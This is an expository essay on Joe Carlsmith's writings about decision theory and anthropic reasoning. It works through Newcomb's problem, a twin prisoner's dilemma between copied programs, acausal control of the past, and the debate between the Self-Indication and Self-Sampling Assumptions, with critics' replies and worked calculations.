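# Joe Carlsmith's essays on acausal control, decision theory and anthropic reasoning

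## The essays and the theories they compare

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Anthropic reasoning studies what you can infer from the fact that you exist and are in your particular situation. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at length about both on his blog, Hands and Cities, and defended two conclusions that many philosophers resist. He argued that a choice can control events it does not cause, including past ones, and that your own existence is evidence, sometimes overwhelming, for worlds with many people in your position.

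Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, and his Effective Altruism Forum profile listed him as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His essay on decision theory, "Can you control the past?", appeared on 27 August 2021. The four-part series *SIA > SSA* followed that autumn. Its first part, *Learning from the fact that you exist*, explains the two anthropic theories in the title. The second part criticises SSA, and the third discusses betting. *SIA > SSA, part 4* (Carlsmith 2021), published on 1 October, answers the main objections to SIA. Some readers then suggested that he look at the universal distribution, a way of assigning probabilities that favours simple hypotheses, and he wrote two posts about it before the end of the year. In the autumn term of 2022 he submitted an Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022). Its first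 chapter reworks the series and gives in full the formulas that the blog posts only sketch.

Both debates use the vocabulary of probability. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A prior is your credence before you take some further evidence into account. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

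Two boxes are in front of you. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday Omega, a superintelligent AI whose predictions are almost always right, predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

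Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probability of everything the act cannot cause. On evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, counting all the evidence the act provides. Let *a* be an act, *K* a possible state of the opaque box, and *U* the value of the result. The two theories then compute expected utility as follows:

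CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*a*, *K*)

EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K* given *a*) × U(*a*, *K*)

The formulas differ only in the probability. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the box is full. Your choice cannot change what Omega did yesterday, so a follower of CDT uses 1% for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. Two-boxing is worth the same $10,000 plus a guaranteed $1,000, or $11,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever probability you start with. A follower of EDT uses a different probability for each act. If you one-box, Omega almost certainly foresaw it and the box is almost certainly full, so one-boxing is worth about $1 million. If you two-box, the box is almost certainly empty, so two-boxing is worth about $1,000.

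The case for taking both boxes is simple and hard to dismiss. Omega has gone, and the opaque box is already full or already empty. A friend who could see inside it would know that you'd be richer taking both, since whatever the opaque box contains, the two together hold $1,000 more. Carlsmith feels the pull of this argument most in a version where the predictor is your great-grandfather, long dead, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for your eighteenth birthday. EDT still favours leaving the visible $1,000 behind, because one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000, against $201,000 for two-boxing (a 20% chance of $1,001,000 and an 80% chance of $1,000). With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

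One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Two-boxers can grant this and blame the predictor, Omega, for giving better options to people who were going to choose irrationally. The typical two-boxer chooses $1,000 over nothing, while the typical one-boxer chooses $1 million over $1,001,000. Two-boxers can also grant that, with advance warning, they might want to become one-boxers before Omega made its prediction. But if Omega paid millions to people who believed that Paris is in Ohio, it could be worth acquiring that belief too, even though it would still be false. The two-boxer's argument rests on the common-sense idea that we act in order to bring things about. The philosopher David Lewis called the alternative "managing the news".

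More philosophers choose two boxes than one, but they are not a majority. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey reports that, of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question, 39% chose two boxes, 31% chose one and 31% gave some other answer (they could endorse more than one option). Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favour two boxes more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks the same data down by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The sample is small, but it suggests that Carlsmith, who one-boxes, disagrees with most specialists. His main reason comes from another case, a prisoner's dilemma between two identical computer programs. He does not consider EDT the final theory either, and suspects that a satisfactory theory would have you follow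 policies chosen in advance.

### Evidence from your own existence

The debate over Newcomb's problem is partly about whether you should treat your own choice as evidence when deciding what to do. The anthropic debate is about another unusual piece of evidence, the fact that you exist.

Consider a set of possible worlds, each with a prior probability. In Carlsmith's set-up the prior already takes in all the ordinary evidence, such as the fairness of a coin or the findings of cosmologists. It even takes in the fact that somebody has exactly your memories and observations. What it leaves out is that this somebody is you. Let *n* be the number of people in a world who are in your epistemic situation, meaning that they have exactly the same evidence as you. Let *r* be the number of people in your reference class, the set of observers from which you are to regard yourself as a random draw. The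 two theories adjust the prior in different ways:

Self-Indication Assumption (SIA): new credence in a world ∝ prior × *n*

Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): new credence in a world ∝ prior × *n*/*r*

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get probabilities, you divide each result by the sum of the results for all the worlds. Under both theories, you then split a world's credence equally among the people in it whom you might be.

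Carlsmith's first case shows why you should update your prior on what you observe. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue jackets. On tails, all ten get red. You wake up in a white room and see that your jacket is red. Before you looked, your credence in heads should have been 1/2. You had a one-in-ten chance of a red jacket on heads and were certain to get one on tails, so seeing it should shift the odds from even to ten to one in favor of tails, which leaves your credence in heads at 1/11.

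SIA and SSA both give heads a probability of 1/11, but they calculate it differently. SIA uses the number of people in red jackets, which is 1 on heads and 10 on tails, so even odds become 1:10. SSA, with all ten people in the reference class, uses the fraction in red jackets, which is 1/10 on heads and 10/10 on tails, so the odds again become 1:10. SSA gets this right only because the reference class is wider than the set of people with your exact evidence. If the class contained nobody else, *n*/*r* would equal 1 in every world where you might exist, and the probability of heads would stay at its prior of 1/2.

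The difficulty is deciding how wide the reference class should be. In the second case, if the coin lands heads, God creates nine chimpanzees in the jungle and only one person, who is in a white room. If it lands tails, he creates no chimpanzees and puts ten people in such rooms. You wake up in one of the rooms and see that you are human. On SIA, the chimpanzees are irrelevant because you know you are not one of them, and the probability of heads is 1/11, as before. On SSA, the answer depends on whether chimpanzees belong to your reference class, which SSA itself does not settle. If they do, you are one of ten on heads, so you had a one-in-ten chance of being in your epistemic situation, and the probability of heads is 1/11. If they do not, everyone in the class is in your situation on either result, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

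The third case makes SIA look much worse, so Carlsmith opens the series with it. God tosses a coin and creates one person in a white room if it lands heads, or a million people in such rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in a white room. On SIA, your credence in heads should be about one in a million. On SSA, it should be 1/2 if the reference class includes only the people in the rooms. Applying SIA to cosmology in the same way leads to the "Presumptuous Philosopher", who is almost certain of whichever theory has more people in our situation. Many philosophers reject SIA for this reason alone.

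Carlsmith illustrates each formula with a story, though he is not fully happy with either one. In the SIA story, God fills a world by drawing possible people in your epistemic situation out of a hat. You might never have been drawn, and your chances were better in worlds that needed more draws. In the SSA story, you were bound to exist in any world containing someone with your evidence, and God then placed you at random in the reference class. Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 book framed the debate and who favours a version of SSA, insists that the theory involves no such mechanism and is only a rule for assigning credences. Carlsmith wonders why the rule would then produce accurate credences, and concedes that a similar question arises for SIA.

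Bostrom and others present SIA as an extra assumption that one can add to SSA. Your existence first favours worlds with more members of your reference class, so you multiply the prior by *r*, the number of members. Then you apply SSA and multiply by *n*/*r*. The *r* cancels, leaving *n*, so this method gives the same results as Carlsmith's formula. Carlsmith still thinks this presentation undersells SIA, because it makes the theory look like a patch on SSA, with one huge adjustment that happens to offset another. A reasoner can simply count the people in their own epistemic situation, without using reference classes.

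On SIA, extra observers count in favour of a hypothesis only if, for all you know, you could be one of them. If you know your jacket is red, a hypothesis doesn't become more likely by adding a billion people in blue jackets. The two-step version has also encouraged the misleading slogan that SIA favours worlds with more observers, which leaves out this condition. The slogan is close to true when you know very little about yourself, because the condition is then easy to meet.

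### Sleeping Beauty and person-moments

In the cases so far, you are unsure which person you are. You can also be unsure what time it is, as in Sleeping Beauty, the best-known puzzle in the field. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after altering her memory so that she cannot tell the second waking from the first. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

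Applying either theory requires counting person-moments, meaning persons at a particular time. There is one person-moment in Beauty's epistemic situation if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. SIA therefore gives heads odds of 1:2, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. On SSA, if the reference class consists of her wakings during the experiment, every person-moment in the class is in her epistemic situation on either result, and the answer is 1/2. Philosophers who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers. SSA doesn't always give the halfer answer, because its result again depends on the reference class. If the class also includes one person-moment from Sunday, SSA gives 3/7.

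The usual objection to a credence of 1/3 in heads is that Beauty has learned nothing since Sunday, when she gave heads 1/2 and already knew she would wake at least once. Carlsmith replies that this treats her as a person who lasts through the week. He assigns the credence to her present person-moment, which might not have existed and was more likely to exist on tails. By Wednesday, when the experiment is over, there is one person-moment in her situation however the coin fell, so her credence under SIA returns to 1/2. How convincing this is depends largely on whether one can think of oneself as a person-moment, and Carlsmith grants that this is debatable.

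Beauty's two wakings after tails need not feel exactly alike. Suppose the experimenters toss a second coin at each waking, silver on one side and gold on the other, and Beauty sees silver. Four possibilities remain: heads with silver, and tails with silver twice, silver then gold, or gold then silver. Their prior odds are 2:1:1:1. SIA doubles the weight of the world with two silver wakings, which gives 2:2:1:1 and a credence of 1/3 in heads. SSA halves the weight of each world with one silver and one gold waking, which gives 2:1:½:½ and a credence of 1/2. The second coin changes neither theory's answer, so Carlsmith can speak loosely of a million people "in your epistemic situation" even if the wrinkles on their hands differ.

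Philosophers are even less settled on the Sleeping Beauty problem than on Newcomb's problem. Of the 429 who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPeople survey, 28% chose one-third, 19% chose one-half, and 54% gave some other response.

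## Whether a choice can control what it does not cause

Carlsmith's main argument against CDT needs no predictor. You are a computer program that wants money for itself and does not care about copies of itself. You are also deterministic, so the same inputs always lead you to the same output. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and run both of you in simulated rooms that match in every detail, down to the whiteboard and the markers. Each of you can either send the other $1 million ("cooperate") or take $1,000 for yourself ("defect"). The distance is so great that even light could not carry news of your choice to your twin in time to matter. Your winnings are as follows:

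| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On CDT you should defect. Defecting pays $1,000 more in either column, and your choice has no effect on which column you are in. Carlsmith calls this "totally crazy". His argument has four premises:

1. Unless a computer malfunctions, you and your twin will choose alike, so either both of you cooperate or both of you defect.
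2. You are free to choose either act, even though you are deterministic.
3. A decision theory is wrong if it values an act using probabilities that you should not hold on the assumption that you perform it.
4. CDT values cooperation in exactly this way.

Suppose you start out 99% confident that your twin will defect. As in Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT uses the same probability to evaluate both acts, and so values defecting at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000. But you will get $1,000 if you defect and $1 million if you cooperate. A different starting credence does not help. An agent who is certain that the twin will defect correctly values defecting at $1,000, but values cooperating at $0.

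A defender of CDT will reject the third premise, because CDT evaluates an act by the probabilities of what it would bring about, and these can differ from what you would believe on learning that you had performed it. Carlsmith has no independent proof that this is a mistake. He relies on how bad the result looks when the correlation is perfect and the agent knows it. Two-boxers complain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, but nobody does that in this case. The argument also doesn't depend on a promise made before the copying, since you could work it out for the first time in the room.

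Carlsmith illustrates the point with the whiteboards. If you want certain words to appear on your twin's board, you can just write them on your own. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you would fail however you tried. He concludes that you have acausal control over the other board, meaning that you can choose what is written on it even though your choice does not cause the writing.

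The argument applies even if the twins don't match perfectly. One might have a red hat and the other a blue one, or the copying might introduce small errors. You might then no longer control every word on the other board, but your choices of button could still be strongly correlated, and Carlsmith thinks you should take into account whatever correlation remains. A light that signals that your twin has already chosen is a more serious difference, because your twin saw no such light and some people reason differently once they believe the other choice has been made.

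### From another room to the past

Carlsmith's argument extends to the past through an old problem about free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* roughly defines determinism as the claim that facts about the past, together with the laws of nature, determine everything that happens, including everything you choose. Incompatibilists hold that we would have no free will if determinism were true. Compatibilists deny this, and Carlsmith's argument depends on the compatibilists being right.

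Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday, together with the program, already fixed what you would do. An incompatibilist infers that you are not free, because freedom to do otherwise would mean freedom to choose the past or the laws, which is absurd. Carlsmith reverses the argument, starting from the premise that you are free to cooperate or defect. Only one of these is consistent with your state on Monday and the program, so in a sense you are free to choose what that state and program would produce. You could check this afterwards by taking an untouched copy of your Monday self out of storage and running it on the same inputs. It would do what you did on Friday.

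Carlsmith distinguishes controlling the past from changing it. Changing Monday would mean that it first went one way and then, because of something you did on Friday, had gone another. Nobody can do that, but in a deterministic world nobody can change the future in that sense either, since only one future was ever going to happen. We still say that people control whether they eat a sandwich, because what they do depends on what they decide. Carlsmith thinks you control Monday's output in the same sense.

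This step requires more than compatibilism. A compatibilist can believe that you are free on Friday and that Monday would have been the same had you chosen differently, and many defenders of CDT believe both.

Carlsmith supports his view with a version of Newcomb's problem that he takes from Gary Drescher. You first play as many practice rounds as you like with Monopoly money. The opaque box is full whenever you one-box and empty whenever you two-box. You try reaching for one box and lunging for the second at the last moment, and you try deceiving yourself, but Omega predicts your choice correctly every time. After enough rounds, you would feel as though you could decide what the box contains, and you would expect the same pattern to continue with real money.

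A two-boxer can still say that you passed up an extra $1,000 in every round where you one-boxed. Carlsmith admits that he has no deep reply, and in Newcomb's problem he does not insist that one-boxing is the only rational choice. He also concedes that the argument weakens as the predictor or the copy becomes less exact. With nothing at stake, you might choose by counting the letters in a sentence, or by spinning round with your eyes shut and pressing the first button you saw. Only an extremely detailed model of you could predict that, and even slightly different twins would soon make different choices. He answers that the correlation that matters is the one when real money is at stake, which may be stronger than the one in the practice rounds. That is reasonable, but the practice rounds were convincing largely because the correlation survived anything you tried, and his answer gives up much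 of that support.

### Correlation, possibility and coin tosses

Several readers objected that "control" is a misleading word for correlation. One compared the twins to two atoms with the same starting position and velocity, which move alike although neither moves the other. Unlike atoms, though, the twins compare outcomes before they act, and the result settles what each of them receives. Carlsmith is willing to give up the word, since his main concern is whether CDT is right. He keeps it because you do get to choose what appears on your twin's whiteboard, and because, when critics complain that followers of EDT are trying to control the past, he wants to answer that this is sometimes the right thing to try.

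A harder objection is that Carlsmith rules out too little. He dismisses outcomes in which the twins choose differently, on the grounds that they are impossible. But if the program is going to defect, mutual cooperation was always impossible too. Any claim about what would have happened if the program had cooperated then starts from a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The best reply is that deliberation concerns what is possible as far as you know. You can tell in advance that the twins will choose alike, but you can't tell which choice they will make until you have decided. Similarly, a chess program's next move is already fixed, but the program still has to compare moves to find it. This reply supports EDT more directly than it supports the idea of acausal control, because it concerns what you should believe given each act and leaves open what would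 have happened if you had acted differently.

Tossing a coin, as other readers proposed, would not break the correlation inside the simulation, because your twin's coin lands the same way as yours. A source of real randomness from outside would break it, but using one would be a poor choice, because your twin would reason as you did and use one too. If each of you cooperated with probability 1/2, you would expect $500,500, about half of what you would get by cooperating. Quantum noise in the hardware would not break the correlation either. Two good calculators give the same answer to the same sum despite such noise, and Carlsmith counts any divergence as a malfunction.

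### What "you" refers to

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has worked on alternatives to CDT, agrees that the twin case refutes CDT. But in notes he sent to Carlsmith and later published, he disputes that anything strange is going on. Carlsmith's puzzle assumes that "you" names one of the two bodies, whereas Soares thinks it names the pattern that both embody. On his view, as long as the twins have had the same experiences, there is no further fact about which one is you. Both bodies move when you act because both are you.

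Perfect copies are rare, so Soares next argues that to cooperate with someone in a prisoner's dilemma, you need only share the part of your mind that makes the decision. He imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who cannot predict what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you will one-box. To do so, she runs your decision procedure but not the rest of your mind. On Soares's account, the box is full because the procedure one-boxes. The procedure controls what happens after each place and time where something runs it, but Soares himself, with his memories and his taste in drawings, does not control the past.

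He compares this to arithmetic. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bet accordingly. Later, someone else tests whether 1,331 is prime and performs the same division along the way. It would be odd to say the longer calculation was responsible for your bet. Similarly, two people on opposite sides of a room who face the same simple game may do the same sum and make the same move without either controlling the other.

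Carlsmith found this coherent, but expected the situation to still feel magical to him because he identifies with his whole self. If a squid-like creature ten light years away ran his decision procedure, it would still seem to him that he controlled something separate from himself and very far away. He also asked whether you don't control the output of your own procedure. Soares replied that the procedure controls him, but granted that someone still torn over Newcomb's problem puts much more of themselves into the decision. Carlsmith suspected that the rest of the dispute was about the best way to talk about the situation.

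Soares is probably right about the twins, since both men would cooperate for much the same reason. But he also says that you cannot control anything earlier than the first instance of your procedure, and a well-known case from academic philosophy concerns a time long before any such instance existed.

### Betting on the past and on the laws

The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes the case in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie must take one of two bets on P. Bet 1 wins her $10 if P is true and loses her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she will now take Bet 2. Suzie believes in determinism and believes that she is free.

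If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But a follower of CDT gives P the same probability *p* whichever bet she takes, because nothing she does now affects the distant past. Bet 1 is then worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11*p* − 10. By this calculation, Bet 1 is $9 better, although she is certain to lose it if she takes it.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher sympathetic to CDT, identified the underlying difficulty in a blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. We have no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems that we should hold both fixed when we compare acts. But under determinism the past and the laws together settle what we do, so we cannot hold both fixed while varying the act. Most causal decision theorists take their account of "would have" statements from David Lewis, and on that account the laws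 vary. Had you acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before your act, when a small miracle would have occurred.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz is not troubled by Suzie's bets. He treats P as in effect a prediction of her act, so the case resembles Newcomb's problem and she should take the bet that CDT recommends. He also suspects that the presentation misleads people. If the bookmaker settles the bets by watching which one Suzie takes, her winnings depend on her act, and CDT too recommends Bet 2.

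Another of Ahmed's cases worries him more. You have strong evidence for a deterministic theory of the laws, and you want to say something true. You can raise your hand to affirm the theory or lower it to deny the theory. Suppose the past and the theory imply that you will lower your hand. With the past held fixed, raising it would make the theory false, so you would be affirming a falsehood. If they instead imply that you will raise your hand, lowering it would make the theory false, so your denial would be true. Denying the theory does at least as well in either case, so CDT seems to recommend denying what you have good reason to believe. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that this is the wrong answer.

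Cian Dorr thinks that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. On this view, CDT gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both cases. Schwarz objects that the past would not be different *because of* what you did, and he doubts that an act deserves credit for good news it does not bring about. Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* raises a technical problem by changing Suzie's proposition so that it concerns whether the laws and the past as it actually was together determine her choice. Dorr's account holds the laws fixed, so the probability is again the same for both bets and CDT again picks the losing one.

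Kment's own rule is to hold fixed everything that your decision does not causally affect, and to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. The rule gives the same answers as EDT if you are certain that those facts determine your act, and the same answers as CDT if you are certain that they do not. If you are unsure, you average the two, weighted by how likely you think it is that your act is predetermined. Under this rule, Carlsmith's twins should cooperate because they know that they are deterministic, but a person who is sure that her choice is not predetermined should two-box, however good the predictor is. Carlsmith could therefore be right about his central case without that case supporting his view of looser correlations.

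Others have tried to repair CDT while keeping more of it. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren blame the standard account of "would have" statements, and one of their two remedies is to extend it to impossible worlds. Adam Elga is less hopeful, arguing in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory that evaluates an act by supposing that you perform it can both endorse a well-supported deterministic law and recommend two-boxing.

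### Could you be the simulation?

Some people have tried to justify one-boxing within causal decision theory. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running an exact simulation of you. The simulation must not know that it is one, or its behaviour would be poor evidence about yours. So you can't know whether you are the simulation, and you might give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes Omega to fill the box.

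One-boxing has the higher expected value if both versions of you care only about the real one's money. Suppose you are 99% confident that each version will one-box. Averaging over whether you are the real version or the simulation, Carlsmith finds that one-boxing is worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505. Now suppose that each version cares only about itself, and that Omega shuts the simulation down as soon as it has chosen. The simulation then gains nothing either way, and the real version gains $1,000 by two-boxing. If you are 99% confident that each version will two-box, one-boxing is worth $5,000 and two-boxing $5,500. Two-boxing is worth more whatever confidence you start with.

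To say that the simulation ought to care about the real person is to criticise its values, which decision theory normally takes as given. The defence also fails for the software twins. Each wants only its own money, so a causal decision theorist who does not know which twin she is should still defect. Carlsmith adds that a predictor might study your genes, or people very like you, without building anything that might be you.

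### EDT as the replacement

EDT gives the answers Carlsmith wants in both cases. Unlike its rivals, it also has the attraction that the value it assigns to an act is the value you should expect if you perform it. Lewis charges that its followers are "managing the news", but Carlsmith replies that this is harder than it sounds. If you are 70% confident that your candidate lost yesterday's election, writing "Favored Candidate Wins" across the newspaper should leave you 70% confident that they lost, so EDT gives you no reason to write it.

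The standard counterexample is the smoking lesion. In this thought experiment, almost everyone who smokes has a fatal lesion, and almost nobody else does. The lesion causes people to smoke, not the other way around. If you enjoy smoking, it seems you should smoke, because you either have the lesion already or never will. But smoking is evidence that you have it, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining.

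Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". Suppose the lesion works by making people want to smoke, and you notice that you want to. If 90% of people with this craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, then smoking gives you no further evidence that you have it, and EDT permits you to smoke. The same reply works for any other influence on your decision that you can detect.

This defence of EDT fails when you cannot see what is influencing you. If the lesion makes you value smoking without your knowing what you value, EDT does seem to recommend abstaining. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has argued that any decision procedure can look bad when the agent lacks a crucial fact, but Carlsmith thinks a good theory ought to avoid this mistake. Making the defence work in every case would also have a drawback. If you had already taken account of everything that shapes your choice,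 the choice itself might give you no further evidence. EDT might then two-box and defect on the twin just as CDT does, and Carlsmith would lose his main reason for being interested in EDT.

The play-money argument does not clearly give the wrong answer in the smoking lesion case. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and you live a million practice lives without ever smoking. If the correlation held, you would never have the lesion, despite the 50% rate. Your choice would then seem to control whether you were born with it, and abstaining would no longer look foolish. Carlsmith finds it more natural to suppose that the correlation would break down once you could smoke or abstain for any reason you liked, and he expects the same of some versions of Newcomb's problem and the twin case.

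Carlsmith is weakly inclined, at least in theory, to prefer evidential decision theory (EDT) to causal decision theory. The counterexample that troubles him most is XOR blackmail, in which a follower of EDT pays a predictor who sends alarming letters. This case is one reason he is interested in policies chosen in advance.

### Votes, prison guards and distant civilizations

Outside thought experiments, how much acausal control matters depends on how strongly people's decisions are correlated. Suppose you live on an isolated island, want turnout to be high elsewhere, and know that the polls everywhere else have closed. Voting could still be worthwhile on EDT if people like you are more likely to have voted given that you vote. That would certainly be true if the other voters were exact copies of you. But most voters have never heard of acausal control, and the more your decision rests on such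 reasoning, the weaker the evidence it gives you about theirs. It might be evidence about turnout among decision theorists, but they are a small group. Carlsmith leaves open whether many people reason in a similar way without putting it into words.

Carlsmith's strangest example concerns prison camps in the First World War. You read about them and hope that the guards were as kind as the evidence allows. You and the guards are human, with similar genes and perhaps vaguely similar ways of deciding. The question is whether this gives you a weak reason to be kinder today. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the answer that the correlation between your choices and theirs is far too small to matter. But he notes that many people will find that answer beside the point, because they object to trying to improve the past at all.

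The stakes grow if the universe is very large, because your choice might then be correlated with those of a great many agents in civilizations you could never contact. Some philosophers argue that this should influence you even if you think acausal reasoning is probably mistaken, because so much more would depend on your choice if that reasoning were sound. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but strongly suspects that anything people did about it now would look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind it turned out to be right. He advises against acting in ways that look stupid by ordinary standards, especially in everyday situations that people are used to handling with common sense.

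## Why Carlsmith prefers the Self-Indication Assumption, and what it costs

The standard objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories, T1 and T2, both of which imply a finite cosmos. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion times as many. The physical evidence favours neither theory, and a cheap experiment will soon decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother. She reasons that she could be any of these observers, so T2 is a trillion times more likely because it contains a trillion times as many people she might be. If the first results favoured T1 by a thousand to one, she would still think T2 a billion times more likely.

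Carlsmith agrees that this is a very bad result, though he has some complaints about the story. If SIA is right, the philosopher would almost never lose a bet against the physicists, even though it is easy to picture her losing her house. He also thinks nobody should be certain of SIA. If you gave SIA 90% credence and SSA 10%, and simply averaged their answers, you would still give T1 about 10% once the evidence favoured it. His main reply is that SSA produces equally extreme confidence in other cases.

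Suppose that humanity will either die out after about 200 billion people have lived or flourish until there have been 200 trillion. Based on what you know about nuclear war and pandemics, you give early extinction a probability of 10%. The same number of people have your exact evidence either way, but their share of the reference class, which here is all humans, is a thousand times larger if humanity dies out early. On SSA, the odds of early extinction therefore rise from 1:9 to 1000:9, a probability of about 99%, a result known as the Doomsday Argument. On SIA, the probability stays at 10%, because the extra people live in the future and you know that you are not one of them.

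An advocate of SSA can weaken the argument by adding outsiders, observers you know you are not, to the reference class. If the class includes vast numbers of aliens who exist whatever happens to us, the length of human history makes little difference to the fraction of the class in your situation. But enough outsiders would also make SSA agree with the Presumptuous Philosopher, because if they far outnumber everyone else on both T1 and T2, the fraction of the class in your situation is about a trillion times larger on T2 than on T1.

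Matthew Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) adds a case about the past. In it, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived, all very similar to us. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, since otherwise we would be very unlikely to find ourselves living so late.

### The fair coin and the boulder

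Carlsmith thinks SSA's overconfidence is the worse of the two because it extends to chance events that have not happened yet. Suppose you are the only person in existence and are wearing a red jacket. God is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will create a million people in blue jackets, and if it lands heads, he will create nobody. On SIA, your credence in heads is 1/2. On SSA, you should be almost certain of heads, because tails would make you one person in a million and one.

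In Carlsmith's next case, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you cannot reach. Beside you is a button that creates a trillion people in blue jackets, and you firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. If the boulder rolls on, you will be one of about a trillion people, so SSA multiplies the odds of a swerve by about a trillion. Even if the initial chance of a swerve was one in a billion, you should now think the puppy is about a thousand times more likely to live than to die. A follower of both SSA and EDT would pay for access to the button.

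Carlsmith believes in acausal control himself, so he has to explain why he objects to this. He answers that he believes in it where it works. He would press the button if a near-perfect predictor put a force field around the puppy whenever, and only when, it foresaw him pressing. But he does not believe that resolving to create people would move a boulder. This is more a judgement about the case than an argument, but a real difference supports it. The software twins choose alike because they run the same program. The only connection between the resolution and the boulder is the way SSA weights worlds, which is what is in dispute.

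A version of the same case is awkward for SIA. A machine will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves, and you are about to enter such a room. Under SIA, you should expect nothing unusual beforehand. Once inside, you should be confident that the boulder swerved, because a swerve would put far more people in your situation. You can therefore foresee that you will soon believe something almost certainly false. Carlsmith compares you to the number 672, drawn from a bucket of a thousand numbers. It would be reasonable for 672 to infer that there had been many draws, and if there was only one, whichever number was drawn would have made that mistake. He concedes that the case is uncomfortable, but thinks it less bad than expecting in advance that the trick will work.

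Adelstein argues that every alternative to SIA has results like the boulder case. In one example, Adam does not yet know who he is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants or has enough to bring the total to 10 billion people. A voice tells him that he is the first human. He was certain to be first if there was only one person, but had a one-in-10-billion chance of being first if there were 10 billion, so he should now be almost sure that he will have no descendants. If God has said that he will have billions unless twenty fair coins all land heads, he should expect twenty heads. On SIA, Adam would have started by favouring the larger population by 10 billion to one, and learning that he was first would have brought him back to even odds.

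Adam can't coherently ignore the news. If he had learned that he was a later human, he would have become certain of the larger population, so ignoring this news would mean expecting that his credence in the larger population could rise but never fall. Milan Ćirković has a subtler reply, that such situations would probably never arise. By his reasoning, you might expect the button to jam. Adelstein answers with a case in which a bomb will destroy an otherwise safe world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes out as 47. Drawing 47 is then the most likely way for humanity to end early, so someone who accepts the Doomsday Argument should expect it.

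### What fixes the reference class

These results all depend on the extra people belonging to your reference class, so an advocate of SSA can try to avoid them by excluding those people. Carlsmith objects that nobody has explained what makes a reference class correct. He asks why his own class could not consist of himself, Winston Churchill, a few distant aliens and the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe*. That class would be absurdly arbitrary, but he also sees no good reason to choose humans over primates, or over people who share his values. The least arbitrary class that still lets you learn from a red jacket is all observers at all times. He considers this the best version of SSA, but it brings back the Doomsday Argument and the boulder.

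Bostrom compares the reference class to a prior. Reasonable people can start with different priors and still agree once the evidence is strong, and he hopes that the sensible conclusions of anthropic reasoning will likewise hold for most reasonable reference classes. Carlsmith grants that this helps, but he thinks a theory is worse for needing a second subjective ingredient besides the prior, especially when nobody can say what that ingredient represents.

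Bostrom also lets the reference class change with your evidence. Suppose a coin is flipped. Heads creates one person in a red jacket, and tails creates one in red and a million in blue. You wake in the dark. On SIA you should be nearly certain of tails, and on SSA your credence in heads is 1/2. Then the light comes on and you see that your jacket is red. On SIA your credence in heads is now 1/2, and on SSA you should be nearly certain of heads. Bostrom wants to answer 1/2 both times. While you are in the dark, he takes the reference class to be people in the dark. Once the light is on, he takes it to be people who know that their jackets are red. At each stage everyone in the class is in your situation, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

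This breaks the ordinary rules for learning from evidence. Seeing that your jacket is red rules out a million people you might have been if the coin landed tails, and nobody if it landed heads, so heads should become more likely. Bostrom replies that you have also lost the information that you are someone who doesn't know the colour of your jacket. But Carlsmith points out that you lose information of that kind every time a clock ticks.

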